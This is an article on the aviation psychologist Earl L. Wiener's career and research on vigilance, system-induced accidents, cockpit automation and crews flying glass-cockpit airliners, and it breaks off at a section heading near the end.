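# Earl L. Wiener: Career and Research in Aviation Human Factors

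## Who was Earl Wiener, and what was his career?

Earl L. Wiener was an American psychologist and military-trained pilot who studied how airline crews work with automated equipment. He taught management science and industrial engineering at the University of Miami, and for more than two decades he also did research for NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He died on 14 June 2013 at the age of 80. Many people in the industry knew him as "a founding father of aviation human factors", according to Aviation Week's obituary, *Aviation Human Factors Expert Earl Wiener Dies*.

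Wiener's reputation rests mostly on work he did after the age of 45. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked whether the automation of airliner cockpits had already gone too far, and Wiener then spent years riding with airline crews to see how they used the automation. This work followed two decades of research on tired watchkeepers, road accidents and air crashes.

### The field and its terms

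Human factors is the study of how people perform in technical systems and how to design equipment, procedures and training to suit them. In the United States it grew largely out of military work. Stuster (2006), in *The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society*, gathered recollections of its first decades. The psychologist Stanley Roscoe recalled that the field's interest in equipment began in the Second World War, when psychologists started to see that cockpit design affected pilots' errors. Roscoe held that the specialist's first job is to decide which functions of a system should go to people and which to machines. He thought machines should monitor people, because "people are poor watchkeepers". Much of Wiener's career concerned the opposite arrangement, in which people monitor the machine that flies the aircraft.

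In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period. Diaz and Hancock write in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that humans "consistently fail" at sustaining attention, although many safety-critical jobs depend on it.

The cockpit changed while Wiener was studying it. In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft with a flight management system, an onboard computer that can guide the aircraft along a route the pilots enter. These aircraft usually had a glass cockpit, in which computer-driven screens replaced most of the dials. Airlines also adopted crew resource management, first called cockpit resource management, which trains crews to use every available person and source of information so that a captain does not fly as if alone.

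### Education, flying and Miami

The fullest short biography of Wiener is in *Human Factors in Aviation* (1988), a textbook he edited with David Nagel, who then ran human factors research at Ames. According to the book, Wiener took a bachelor's degree in psychology at Duke University and a doctorate in psychology and industrial engineering at Ohio State University. He served as a pilot in both the US Air Force and the US Army, and held ratings for aeroplanes and helicopters. This background was useful in his later work, because his flying experience could help him understand what a crew was doing, and his training in industrial engineering would lead him to look for the causes of mistakes in how work was organised.

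Neither the 1988 biography nor the longer of the magazine's two tributes, Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013), gives a year for Wiener's doctorate, military service, Miami appointment or retirement. Other documents help narrow down some of these dates. The earliest, Wiener's *Knowledge of Results in a Monitoring Task* (1962), is a report for the Air Force published under the University of Miami's name in August of that year, when he was 29 or 30. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) still listed him at Miami. If he stayed there throughout, he spent at least thirty-five years at the university. He retired no earlier than 1997, unless the council listed him after he had stepped down.

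### Watching for rare signals

People who monitor radar screens or instrument panels seldom have anything to report, and they seldom learn about the signals they missed. In the 1962 report, Wiener tested whether training could make up for this by varying two things a trainer can control: how often signals appear, and how much trainees hear about their own performance, which psychologists call knowledge of results.

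He used a task like the one the British psychologist Norman Mackworth devised in the 1940s. In Mackworth's version, a pointer moves round a blank dial in small steps, and the watcher has to report the occasional double step. On the first day, Wiener had people do the task for 48 minutes with 16, 32 or 48 signals, and with full, partial or no feedback on their results. On the second day, everyone did the same task, with 32 signals and no feedback. Any difference between the groups on day two therefore had to come from how they had trained on day one.

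The groups that had trained with feedback and frequent signals detected a larger share of the signals on both days. Their performance still declined during each session, as is usual. False alarms varied so much between individuals that the comparison between groups was unreliable, though partial feedback may have encouraged more of them than either full feedback or none. Wiener recommended using full feedback and frequent signals to train people for jobs that would offer neither.

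That advice goes a little beyond the experiment. The second-day test had one signal every ninety seconds on average, the middle rate of the three, whereas a pilot may wait months for a particular instrument to fail. The experiment could not show whether the benefit would hold when signals are that rare, or last longer than a day.

Wiener continued to work on the subject through the 1960s, and his publications included a study with G. K. Poock of music and other background sound during visual monitoring. Vigilance researchers still cited his 1967 paper decades later. Szalma (1997), in a master's thesis at the University of Cincinnati, called it influential and summarised it as arguing that training for vigilance is mostly general, so practice on one watching task may carry over to another. If so, a training programme could teach watchkeeping once instead of separately for every display. Szalma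 took up the question because automation was giving more and more people monitoring jobs.

Later research has supported the finding that feedback helps, but researchers haven't agreed on why. Diaz and Hancock set out to determine whether it works by informing watchers or by motivating them. The distinction matters for Wiener's recommendation because the benefit should outlast the training if feedback teaches people what a signal looks like, but fade once feedback stops if it mainly motivates them. Wiener's second-day result fits the first explanation somewhat better, though people could also stay motivated overnight.

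### From the careless pilot to the system

In the vigilance experiments, Wiener varied how often signals came and what feedback the job provided, on the assumption that these conditions, and not just the watcher, could explain missed signals. He later applied the same assumption to accidents. The biography in *Human Factors in Aviation* mentions that he also studied road safety and accidents to elderly people, but it gives no findings. By the late 1970s he was writing about air crashes.

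His first major paper on them concerned controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a crew flies a working, controllable aircraft into the ground or water without realising it. In December 1972, as Wiener and Curry later recounted, an Eastern Airlines jet descended into the ground near Miami, close to Wiener's own university, while its crew were busy with a landing-gear light. Such accidents look like clear pilot error because the aircraft could have flown on.

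Wiener (1977), in *Controlled Flight into Terrain Accidents*, instead treated the recent cases as "system-induced errors", mistakes that a complicated air traffic control system had given people ample opportunity to make. Pilots and controllers could misunderstand each other, crews could have too much to do at once, and visual illusions could mislead pilots. Noise-abatement procedures and government regulation also shaped how crews flew near the ground. Wiener examined the warning devices meant to catch these errors, in the cockpit and on controllers' radar, and discussed why the human factors profession had played so small a part in air traffic control.

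Three years later, Wiener made a similar argument about collisions in *Midair Collisions* (1980), which started from three disasters. Two jumbo jets had collided on the runway at Tenerife in 1977. In 1978 there were midair collisions at Memphis and then, in September, at San Diego, where a Boeing 727 airliner and a small Cessna collided. The San Diego accident led the public to demand that officials "do something". Two of the proposals were to tighten controls on aircraft flying under visual flight rules, whose pilots are largely responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic, and to enlarge the airspace in which controllers direct every aircraft. Private and business flyers, the Federal Aviation Administration and Congress then fought over who would get which airspace.

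Wiener thought this fight was a large part of the trouble, which explains the word "realpolitik" in the paper's subtitle. He believed the air traffic control system had come to emphasise allocating airspace and political compromise, when it should have dealt directly with the problems that pilots and controllers faced. A new airspace boundary might satisfy Congress, but it would do little to fix a design that led a controller or a pilot into a mistake.

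These two papers shifted attention from the pilot's character to what had made the error likely. If a crew crashed because it was careless, the remedy is discipline or a better crew. But if the procedure, the radio exchange and the workload all contributed to the mistake, another crew may well repeat it, and the remedy lies with whoever writes the procedures. Wiener could argue this while accepting that the pilots had erred.

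The accident papers relied on a different kind of evidence from the vigilance work. In 1962 Wiener could vary the signal rate and observe the effect. The accident papers drew on cases that had already ended badly. Such cases can show how a system leads people into error, but they cannot show how many crews coped with the same arrangements on the same day, or how many accidents a given reform would prevent. To learn that, someone would have to watch ordinary flights, which Wiener went on to do under NASA's sponsorship.

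### The tie with NASA

The 1988 biography dates his work with Ames from 1979. Aviation Week wrote that his research on people and computers in the cockpit began in "the early 1980s", but that is imprecise if it refers to all his work with Ames, because his report with Curry, who worked there, was already in print in June 1980. According to a footnote to Wiener and Curry, Wiener belonged to the departments of management science and industrial engineering at Miami and was a visiting research scientist at Ames under an Intergovernmental Personnel Agreement. Such agreements let a US federal agency borrow a specialist from a university for a limited time, while the specialist keeps the university post.

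After the visit, Wiener worked with Ames for many years from outside the agency. A NASA co-worker who spoke to Aviation Week remembered him as "an ongoing grantee", meaning that Ames paid for his projects while he remained a professor. The series in which NASA issued his reports fit this description. The 1980 paper was a Technical Memorandum, a series NASA uses mainly for work from inside the agency, but an archived web page headed *Earl Wiener* lists his 1991 study of crew communication and his 1993 report on managing human error as Contractor Reports, the series for work that NASA pays outsiders to do.

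The arrangement gave Wiener access that a professor of management science would have struggled to get alone. He usually observed from the jump seat, the spare seat in an airliner's cockpit, where he could watch pilots at work on scheduled flights. According to Aviation Week, he worked on NASA projects for more than two decades while keeping what the magazine called his "day job" at Miami.

### Offices and honours

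Wiener became president of the Human Factors Society, the main American body in his profession. The society, now called the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists him as a member of its Executive Council in 1986–1987 and as president in 1988–1989. The printed proceedings of its 1989 meeting open with his paper "Reflections on Human Error: Matters of Life and Death", which an online bibliography lists under the name *Earl L. Wiener*. By 1988 he was a fellow of both the society and the American Psychological Association, though his biography does not date either election.

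In 1997 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society gave Wiener the Arnold M. Small President's Distinguished Service Award. The society created the award in 1985 for people whose career-long contributions had brought honour to the profession and the society, and has usually given it to one person a year.

The same year, Wiener returned to the subject of his accident papers as a member of the National Research Council panel that produced *Flight to the Future*, a study of human factors in air traffic control. Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois chaired the panel, whose members included the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, both leading researchers on automation. Wiener had complained in 1977 that his profession had too little influence in air traffic control. Twenty years later, the council was seeking advice on human factors in that field from a panel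 that included several of the profession's best-known members.

In March 2001 Delta Air Lines gave Wiener a lifetime achievement award for his contributions to aerospace safety. The award was named after him, and he was its first recipient. Delta presented it at a three-day symposium on captains' leadership, where Wiener gave one of the keynote speeches to an audience from airlines, universities and governments around the world. Alan Price, a retired captain who ran Delta's leadership course for captains from 1996 to 2001, told Aviation Week that the course had drawn heavily on Wiener's work. Price recalled only two later recipients of the award: Al Haynes, the airline captain known for the 1989 crash-landing at Sioux City, and Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who studied how flight crews work together.

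### Students and colleagues

The accounts of Wiener as a teacher date from just after his death, when people were unlikely to criticize him, but they are specific enough to be useful. Asaf Degani was his student for several years and then worked with him on NASA projects, mostly on aviation safety and checklist design. By 2013 Degani was a technical fellow at General Motors, and he credited Wiener's research on vigilance and automation with opening up the study of how people and automated systems interact.

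Soon after finishing graduate school, Deborah Boehm-Davis shared an office with Wiener for a year on a NASA project. She never studied under him, but she called him "a great mentor to me in the human factors profession". She became president of the society in 1993, five years after he did, and later a dean at George Mason University.

His influence also reached students he had never met. The NASA co-worker who called him a grantee told Aviation Week that Wiener would publish a paper and 25 people would then write theses on the topic. The number is surely a figure of speech, but Wiener did often raise questions and leave much of the answering to others. He was fond of unicycles and made sure that all his graduate students could ride one, which Degani remembered as "a kind of unofficial requirement for graduation".

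## What did Wiener and Curry argue about cockpit automation in 1980?

By 1980, small, cheap microprocessors had made it practical to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. In their NASA memorandum, which the journal *Ergonomics* published that October, Wiener and Curry doubted that automation could remove human error, as many designers hoped it would. They agreed with most writers on the subject that machines are very good at moment-to-moment control and that people are poor at watching machines. But somebody still has to set up the equipment, monitor it and take over when it fails, and that person can make a mistake at any of these points.

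By 1980, engineers could automate almost any cockpit function, and Wiener and Curry asked whether they should. They thought it "highly questionable" that handing functions to machines always makes the whole system safer, and they saw "some reason to believe" that cockpit automation had already passed its best point. They considered it unrealistic to halt automation until everyone understood its effects, and instead asked designers and airlines to proceed carefully and watch for signs of problems in training and on ordinary flights.

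Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, writes that the ergonomist Elwyn Edwards had already criticised a tendency in 1976 to automate whatever engineers could, whether or not it was desirable. Wiener and Curry cited Edwards and added accident cases and a list of design guidelines.

Wiener and Curry also thought two popular images of automation were exaggerated, if not simply wrong. One shows machines as tyrants that degrade people and put them out of work, as in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*. The other shows them as quiet, faultless servants that eliminate human error.

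### The case for automation

Wiener and Curry identified three forces behind cockpit automation: technology, safety and economics. They saw technology as what made automation possible, and safety and economics as its goals. On safety, they noted that "human error" accounted for more than half of aircraft accidents, but warned that the term might include errors by controllers, weather forecasters and mechanics as well as pilots.

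Wiener and Curry's best example of a device that had helped was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or approaching it too fast. After Congress mandated it in 1974, far fewer airliners flew into terrain, in the United States and worldwide. Pilots often denounced the system for its false alarms. Wiener and Curry considered these alarms annoying and potentially dangerous, but still judged the system very favourably overall.

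Later evidence supports that verdict. The NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) also described a sharp fall in these accidents and some evidence that incidents of controlled flight "toward terrain" had replaced them. If so, crews were still losing track of the ground, but the alarm was warning them in time to avoid it.

The economic case for automation rested largely on fuel. A gallon of jet fuel cost about 38 cents in 1978 and 70 cents by the end of 1979, and forecasters expected it to pass a dollar by the end of 1980. Automatic equipment could save fuel by flying more efficient climbs and descents and by shortening flights. Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of one major US airline in which a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%. That gain is large partly because the airline's profits were thin. If the whole saving became profit, its fuel bill must have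 been nearly eight times its profit. Wiener and Curry thought automation in the cockpit and in air traffic control could easily save 3%, and they expected it to be a very good investment even after the cost of equipment and training.

### How automation went wrong

Wiener and Curry then described seven kinds of trouble. Sometimes the equipment fails. In one incident reported in a cockpit newsletter, a device for levelling the aircraft at a chosen altitude malfunctioned, and the aircraft went well below that altitude because the pilots hadn't noticed. In other cases the equipment works but the crew have set it up wrongly. One crew entered their starting position as a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither they nor the navigation computer detected the mistake before take-off, and they had to turn back because they couldn't reset the computer in the air.

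A crew can also believe a false alarm or disregard a true one. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver when its control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall. The airspeed was normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but they had a split second to decide. They abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. At Rochester, New York, in July 1978, the captain of an Allegheny Airlines jet continued an approach despite three ground proximity warnings. The jet crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person.

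In the accident to a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller airliner, on 10 March 1979, a fault in the automation led to a mistake by the crew. The propeller of a dead engine drags on the aircraft, so pilots "feather" it, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The Nord had a device that did this automatically during take-off and the first part of the climb if it sensed a loss of power. The device was meant to keep a crew from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush after a failure.

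The aircraft took off westbound from Los Angeles, and soon after the wheels came up the device feathered the right propeller. The right engine had not lost power, but a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew needed to secure the right engine, add power on the left, adjust the controls and climb to a safe height before returning. Instead they made the mistake the device was meant to prevent and shut down the left engine, which was still working. The aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Investigators learned that false feathering was not unusual on this type of aircraft.

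The 1972 Eastern Airlines accident near Miami shows a failure to monitor. The crew of the Lockheed L-1011 were preparing to land on a clear night when the landing-gear light failed to come on. Controllers sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, with the autopilot flying, while the crew looked into the problem. The captain and first officer removed the light fitting to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral.

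The crew had several chances to notice the descent. Their instruments showed it, an altitude alert chimed loudly enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick it up, and a radar controller who saw the altitude falling made an ambiguous inquiry. The crew flew into the ground without realising that they had left 2,000 feet.

Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots had "a disconcerting way of failing 'gracefully'", so smoothly that a crew might not notice until the aircraft was badly off course or out of control. They recalled a Pan American Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after its autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet, a case Wiener had already used in his 1962 report on vigilance. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a review of later accidents, describes a similar dive by a Boeing 747 in 1985. When one engine lost power, the autopilot held the aircraft on course with larger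 and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the crew recovered with only a few seconds left.

The last problem Wiener and Curry described was loss of flying skill. They admitted that no accident investigation had yet named it as a contributing factor. Their evidence came from people who trained pilots. One training manager reported that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline had doubled their en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to become captains. Some pilots regularly switched the autopilot off to stay in practice.

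The Federal Aviation Administration has since taken up this concern. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which draws on aviation for lessons in medicine, notes that the agency has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco as evidence that the problem persists.

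### Automating control and automating monitoring

Wiener and Curry counted warning systems as cockpit automation because these systems take over the job of watching, although the term usually refers to autopilots and other equipment that helps steer the aircraft. They treated control and monitoring as separate scales, each running from manual to automatic. A pilot flying by hand with a ground proximity warning system has manual control and some automatic monitoring, since the system checks on the pilot. When a machine flies the aircraft, the pilot monitors the machine. Wiener and Curry expected high workload and fatigue at the manual end, and boredom, complacency and a loss of competence at the automatic end.

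Given this distinction, a designer worried about human error can also add an automatic monitor and leave the pilot at the controls. But warnings had problems too. Manufacturers had tended to add one for any condition that had figured in a recent serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions, and the later 747 had 455. A single fault could set off many at once, some of them misleading. The industry hoped for "smart" systems that would rank alarms and suppress the obviously false ones. Wiener and Curry asked whether the logic would become too complicated for crews to check, leading them to rely on it too much.

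Wiener and Curry pictured control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop contains corrections too fast for a person to make, such as damping the aircraft's side-to-side oscillations. The next loops contain steering and navigation, which the pilot and the autopilot can share. The outermost loop contains occasional decisions, such as where to land if the destination closes. Wiener and Curry predicted that pilots would always make these decisions, partly because of legal liability and social pressure, and that the computer would offer alternatives.

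Specialists disagreed most sharply about landing in poor visibility. Some wanted the pilot to fly the approach with a head-up display, which shows flight information in the pilot's forward view. Others thought a pilot could only add error and should leave the landing to the autopilot.

Wiener and Curry left much of this as questions for research, grouped into five areas: control, skills, monitoring, alarms, and the psychological and social effects on crews. They suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Crews expect unreliable equipment to fail and become good at coping when it does, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between can seem more dependable than it is.

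Wiener and Curry also saw a gap in vigilance research, including the kind Wiener had done in 1962. Those studies mostly tested whether people could detect a simple signal, such as a light, whereas a pilot often has to infer a problem from several readings. Suppose an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons to get there, so with only 40 it will not arrive, even though each instrument reading may look normal.

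### The guidelines

The paper offered fifteen guidelines, which Wiener later reprinted in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993). Wiener and Curry warned that these were not specifications and that some conflicted.

Several guidelines were meant to help crews understand and check the equipment. A system should be easy to interpret, because a crew who can't follow what it is doing will struggle to notice or diagnose a malfunction. It should also do the job the way its users want. Older autopilots rocked the wings uncomfortably when following radio beacons, so many pilots left that function off even on coast-to-coast flights. Pilots differ in how much automation they want, and the design should allow for this without letting the choice affect overall performance. Crews need a way to check what they have entered, because many failures come from set-up mistakes rather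 than the hardware. They also need thorough training in how the system normally behaves so that they can recognise abnormal behaviour.

Wiener and Curry argued that pilots' workload could be too high or too low. Automation should prevent the worst peaks, because pilots put monitoring second to any event that demands action. A computer can't easily detect when a pilot has too much to do, so pilots must learn to use automation for help. If automation leaves the crew with very little to do, they should have extra duties to keep them involved and make them harder to distract. Wiener and Curry insisted that these duties be meaningful and relate to the main task.

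The Miami accident suggests that this advice is difficult to apply. Checking the landing gear was a meaningful duty that bore directly on the flight, but it distracted the crew from their altitude.

Wiener and Curry wanted false alarms to be rare enough that crews would keep taking alarms seriously. An alarm with several possible triggers should show which one set it off, something early ground proximity warning systems often failed to do. It should also show how urgent the danger is. Pilots who have time will check whether an alarm is genuine, so the cockpit should let them do this quickly, for example with a press-to-test light. Crews should experience every form of alarm in training, along with many of the possible combinations.

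### How far the evidence goes

Wiener and Curry chose their cases to illustrate problems, which they do well, but the cases cannot show how common those problems were. The paper does not count the flights on which automatic feathering helped a Nord crew, or the crews who noticed an autopilot disengage and took over. Wiener and Curry compared accidents before and after a device's introduction only for the ground proximity warning system, and that comparison favours automation.

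The suggestion that automation had passed its optimum has even less support. Finding an optimum requires measuring performance at several levels of automation, and Wiener and Curry had no such measurements. They would also have had to say what they were optimising. Elsewhere in the paper they list safety, passenger comfort, economy, cooperation with other traffic and a good working environment as goals of a flight, and they acknowledge that some can conflict. For example, the best level of automation for fuel economy may not be the best for maintaining a pilot's skills.

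Later evidence mostly goes against the suggestion if it refers to overall safety. Billings found no evidence that highly automated aircraft had made airline flying less safe, though he found a new class of accidents and incidents linked to automation. According to Gawron, pilots in an Australian government survey published in 1998 said automation was not excessive, although many of their complaints were about not knowing what the autopilot was doing. In 1993, Wiener acknowledged that a simulator study had not supported his and Curry's related idea that automation makes errors more severe.

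The narrower claim, that automation changes the errors people make, has held up much better. Researchers also began to answer some of the paper's questions. According to Strauch, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Billings found from incident reports that, after long periods of dependable service, pilots had come to rely mainly on warning devices meant as a backup.

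### The workshop and later guidelines

NASA and the industry held a workshop to work out which questions needed research. The participants again asked whether airlines should always automate tasks that pilots had done by hand. The workshop's report, *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues, 1981), appeared in January 1981, seven months after the memorandum. Wiener was one of its four authors, along with Deborah Boehm-Davis, who later remembered him as a mentor.

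The report also described the benefits of automation. Automation could do things that people could not do safely, cheaply or quickly enough, such as avoiding a collision at close quarters, and it could find better solutions than people in tasks like managing fuel. But the workshop mainly produced a list of research questions and did not settle how much automation was appropriate. Boehm-Davis and colleagues published a journal version of the report in *Ergonomics* in October 1983.

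Charles Billings, who had worked at Ames, reprinted the guidelines in an appendix to his 1997 book *Aviation automation*. In the chapter *Automation* of a 2003 design standard, the Federal Aviation Administration cited the 1980 paper as one of its sources for the warning that automation can distract people, bore them or add to their work. The agency also told designers not to automate simply because the technology was available, but credited that rule to Billings.

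### Bainbridge and the irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and cites Wiener and Curry twice. She used their 1980 paper to support her view that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also credited them with seeing that designers could no longer just give people and machines the tasks each does best, because this ignores how the two work together and how people keep up their skills.

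Bainbridge was more pessimistic about monitoring than Wiener and Curry, who wanted airlines to train and motivate crews to monitor well. She held that even a highly motivated person can watch something for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. She also doubted the usual remedy of making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This fits Wiener and Curry's warning against make-work. They worried most about moderately reliable equipment, but Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

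Bainbridge's 1983 paper has been more widely read than Wiener and Curry's. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing hers and 564 citing theirs, according to Strauch, a retired accident investigation specialist whose article is a tribute to Bainbridge. Strauch suggests that her paper reached more people because it was succinct and covered many industries, and that readers may have been more receptive in 1983 than in 1980. Wiener and Curry had invited readers to apply their analysis to air traffic control and nuclear power, but nearly all their cases came from aircraft. Bainbridge also explained that problems with automation recur because designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including rescuing the system when it fails.

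Her formulation is prominent in recent writing about artificial intelligence. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies it to designers who use AI tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who supervise AI agents, and argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote the 1980 paper's statement that automating control and automating monitoring are independent. They object to the reassuring phrase "human in the loop" because it can describe either someone who only receives information or someone who can change what the system does. An organisation can therefore advertise human oversight without explaining what the person can see or stop.

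## What did Wiener find when he studied crews flying automated airliners?

After their 1980 paper, Wiener and Curry examined how crews managed automation on ordinary flights. As airlines received more automated aircraft, Wiener studied crews moving to the DC-9-80 and the Boeing 757, and Curry studied crews moving to the Boeing 767. Wiener later led a simulator experiment and a study of training at Continental Airlines. Pilots mostly liked the new aircraft, but many said that the automation surprised them, kept their eyes inside the cockpit, or added work when they were already busy.

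### Questionnaires, interviews and the jump seat

Wiener's main tool was a questionnaire in which volunteer pilots rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale. Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) wrote in *Transition to Glass*, their report on Continental, that surveys were cheap and typically reached 100 to 200 pilots, while a single simulator session could cost $2,400.

Questionnaires record what pilots believe about their flying, so they miss errors the pilots never noticed. Pilots who volunteer may also differ from those who decline. Wiener and colleagues saw no obvious bias of this kind at Continental, but said they had not settled the question. Interviews let pilots explain their answers and raise problems the researchers hadn't thought of, but they depend on the same opinions and memories.

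An observer in the jump seat can see what crews do on real flights. But the observer needs to understand the aircraft and air traffic control, and crews may behave differently when someone is taking notes. The events of most interest are also rare. If a certain error happens on one flight in a hundred, an observer who watches forty flights has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

### The first field studies

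In *Computers in the Cockpit*, Wiener (1983) reported early results from the DC-9-80, a more automated version of the DC-9 later renamed the MD-80. He found the equipment generally reliable but warned that crews might misuse or underuse it if designers neglected human factors.

The full report, *Human factors in cockpit automation* (Wiener, 1985), followed two years later. Wiener studied two groups of airline pilots, all highly experienced in older DC-9s, so any trouble they had was more likely to come from the new equipment than from inexperience with jets. The equipment included a digital flight guidance system and an autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Wiener paid most attention to the first 200 hours of airline flying after training, when some pilots found it hard to adapt. He also examined what pilots and airlines were doing to prevent the loss of manual skill.

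Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, analysed 102 questionnaires from 767 pilots at three airlines. He also interviewed about 20 pilots and eight check pilots, who assess other pilots. A NASA observer rode on about 40 ordinary flight segments. Most pilots enjoyed the 767 more than older aircraft and used the automation because they found it useful. They knew their manual skills might fade and flew by hand to prevent it. Curry saw no sign that their skills had declined, although he had not set out to test them.

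The most common surprises came from how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. One pilot described extending the speed brakes to lose height, but the throttles then increased engine power. Curry concluded that many pilots needed training to turn the automation off when something odd happened, because they tended to try to solve the problem by programming it.

### The 1985 argument for a more active pilot

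In a 1985 paper, Wiener argued that the industry should reconsider the usual advice that people should monitor automatic devices. He proposed returning pilots to a more active role in control, with computers helping them make decisions. He was not asking airlines to remove the automation, and he complained that journalists and other critics outside aviation dwelt on its faults and ignored its benefits.

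The vigilance research supports him, since it shows that people are bad at watching for rare events. Under his proposal, a computer might compare several possible descents and leave the pilot to choose one and fly it. Having to choose gives the pilot a reason to keep track of the flight.

The argument for giving pilots a more active role works better for some tasks than for others. Wiener and Curry themselves accepted that machines are very good at moment-to-moment control, so a pilot who holds altitude by hand for hours may be more involved but also less precise and more tired. A more active role also means more work, and some crews flying the new aircraft already complained that they had too much.

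### The Boeing 757

Wiener (1989) studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years and reported the results in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*. The pilots were enthusiastic about flying the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. They also said that air traffic control limited their use of the advanced features. For example, the flight management system could plan an efficient descent, but a controller might then order a different one.

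The pilots especially liked the electronic map, which showed their position and route at a glance. Those who went back to older aircraft missed it more than anything else, and at first they struggled to work out their position from separate instruments. Most said they readjusted within a trip or two.

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, who repeated part of Wiener's survey in 1998, note in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that his pilots were sharply and almost evenly divided over whether automation reduced their total workload. An average would have wrongly suggested that most of them were neutral. Wiener offered a partial explanation in his 1990 conference paper, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*: the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. Two pilots could therefore describe the same flight differently, depending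 on which kind of work they had in mind.

Pilots also worried about time spent looking down at the computer. In one incident that a pilot reported to NASA's confidential reporting system, a controller told the crew to cross a point at 24,000 feet. One pilot set 10,000 feet by mistake, and both then looked down to program the descent. They were already passing 22,000 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

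Many crews made their own rules for staying in practice. Some flew by hand until they first levelled off, and others hand-flew at least one instrument approach per trip. About 90% of the 757 pilots who answered Wiener's questionnaire said they tried to fly part of every trip by hand. Their airlines did not always encourage it. One captain complained that examiners had spent his whole career turning equipment off during tests and that "now they make us turn everything on".

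Wiener's best-known finding from this period is that pilots asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Crews may ask these questions even when the equipment is working perfectly, because they can't predict what it will do.

### Clumsy automation

Clumsy automation reduces the crew's work when they have little to do and adds to it when they are busiest. Later writers often credit Wiener with the idea, but it is uncertain where he first used the phrase. A presentation to GSAW (2013), a workshop on satellite ground systems, attributes to him a 1988 remark that some glass cockpits used automation clumsily and created bottlenecks when workload was high. The presentation also cites a 1995 magazine article for the remark, so the quotation may be second-hand. If the attribution is right, he had the idea and nearly the wording by 1988.

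The problem can arise when a 757 is descending with the approach to one runway already in the flight management system, and a controller assigns another runway. One pilot has to select the new approach, clear what remains of the old route, and check the heights and speeds at each point. The other pilot should confirm the changes before the crew activates them. Meanwhile, the crew must slow the aircraft, run checklists, answer the radio and look out for other traffic.

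At 240 knots and a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft travels eight nautical miles and descends 3,000 feet during two minutes of reprogramming. A crew in an older cockpit would tune a radio beacon, set a course and turn, with less information but less typing. During the cruise, by contrast, the computer had saved the 757 crew some routine navigation when they had little else to do.

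Curry's 767 pilots had complained about how long it took to reprogram an approach, and one wanted to clear the old approach in a single step. Faster equipment would help, but the crew can also stop programming and steer with simpler autopilot settings or by hand. So the work a runway change creates depends partly on whether the crew's training and airline have made them comfortable doing that.

In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew accepted a change of runway. According to Wiener and colleagues, the pilots did not clearly understand where they were and relied too much on the automation when basic instruments and manual flying would have been enough.

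Researchers have since applied the idea beyond aviation. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* lists operating rooms, nuclear plants and space stations among places where automation may add work at the worst moment.

### Traditional and automated cockpits compared

The field studies had no comparison group, so Wiener had to rely on pilots' memories of their earlier aircraft. In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (1991), Wiener, Chidester and colleagues compared two cockpits directly using line-oriented flight training, in which a crew flies a whole airline trip in a simulator in real time and deals with problems on the way. Volunteer airline crews flew the same trip in either a traditional DC-9-30 or an MD-88, a version of the same aircraft with a glass cockpit. Observers and simulator instructors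 supplied most of the performance ratings.

The differences were generally small, but all of them favoured the older aircraft. Crews of the newer MD-88 rated their own workload higher. Errors in the two aircraft did not differ significantly in severity, though Wiener and Curry had suspected they would.

These results count against the expectation that automation would lighten the crew's work, but they don't show that the older cockpit was better overall. Each crew flew only one of the two aircraft, so differences between the pilots may have affected the results, and researchers can't measure fuel savings or reliability over thousands of flights from a single simulated trip. Eight years later, Wiener and colleagues still considered the workload question open.

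### Continental's move to glass

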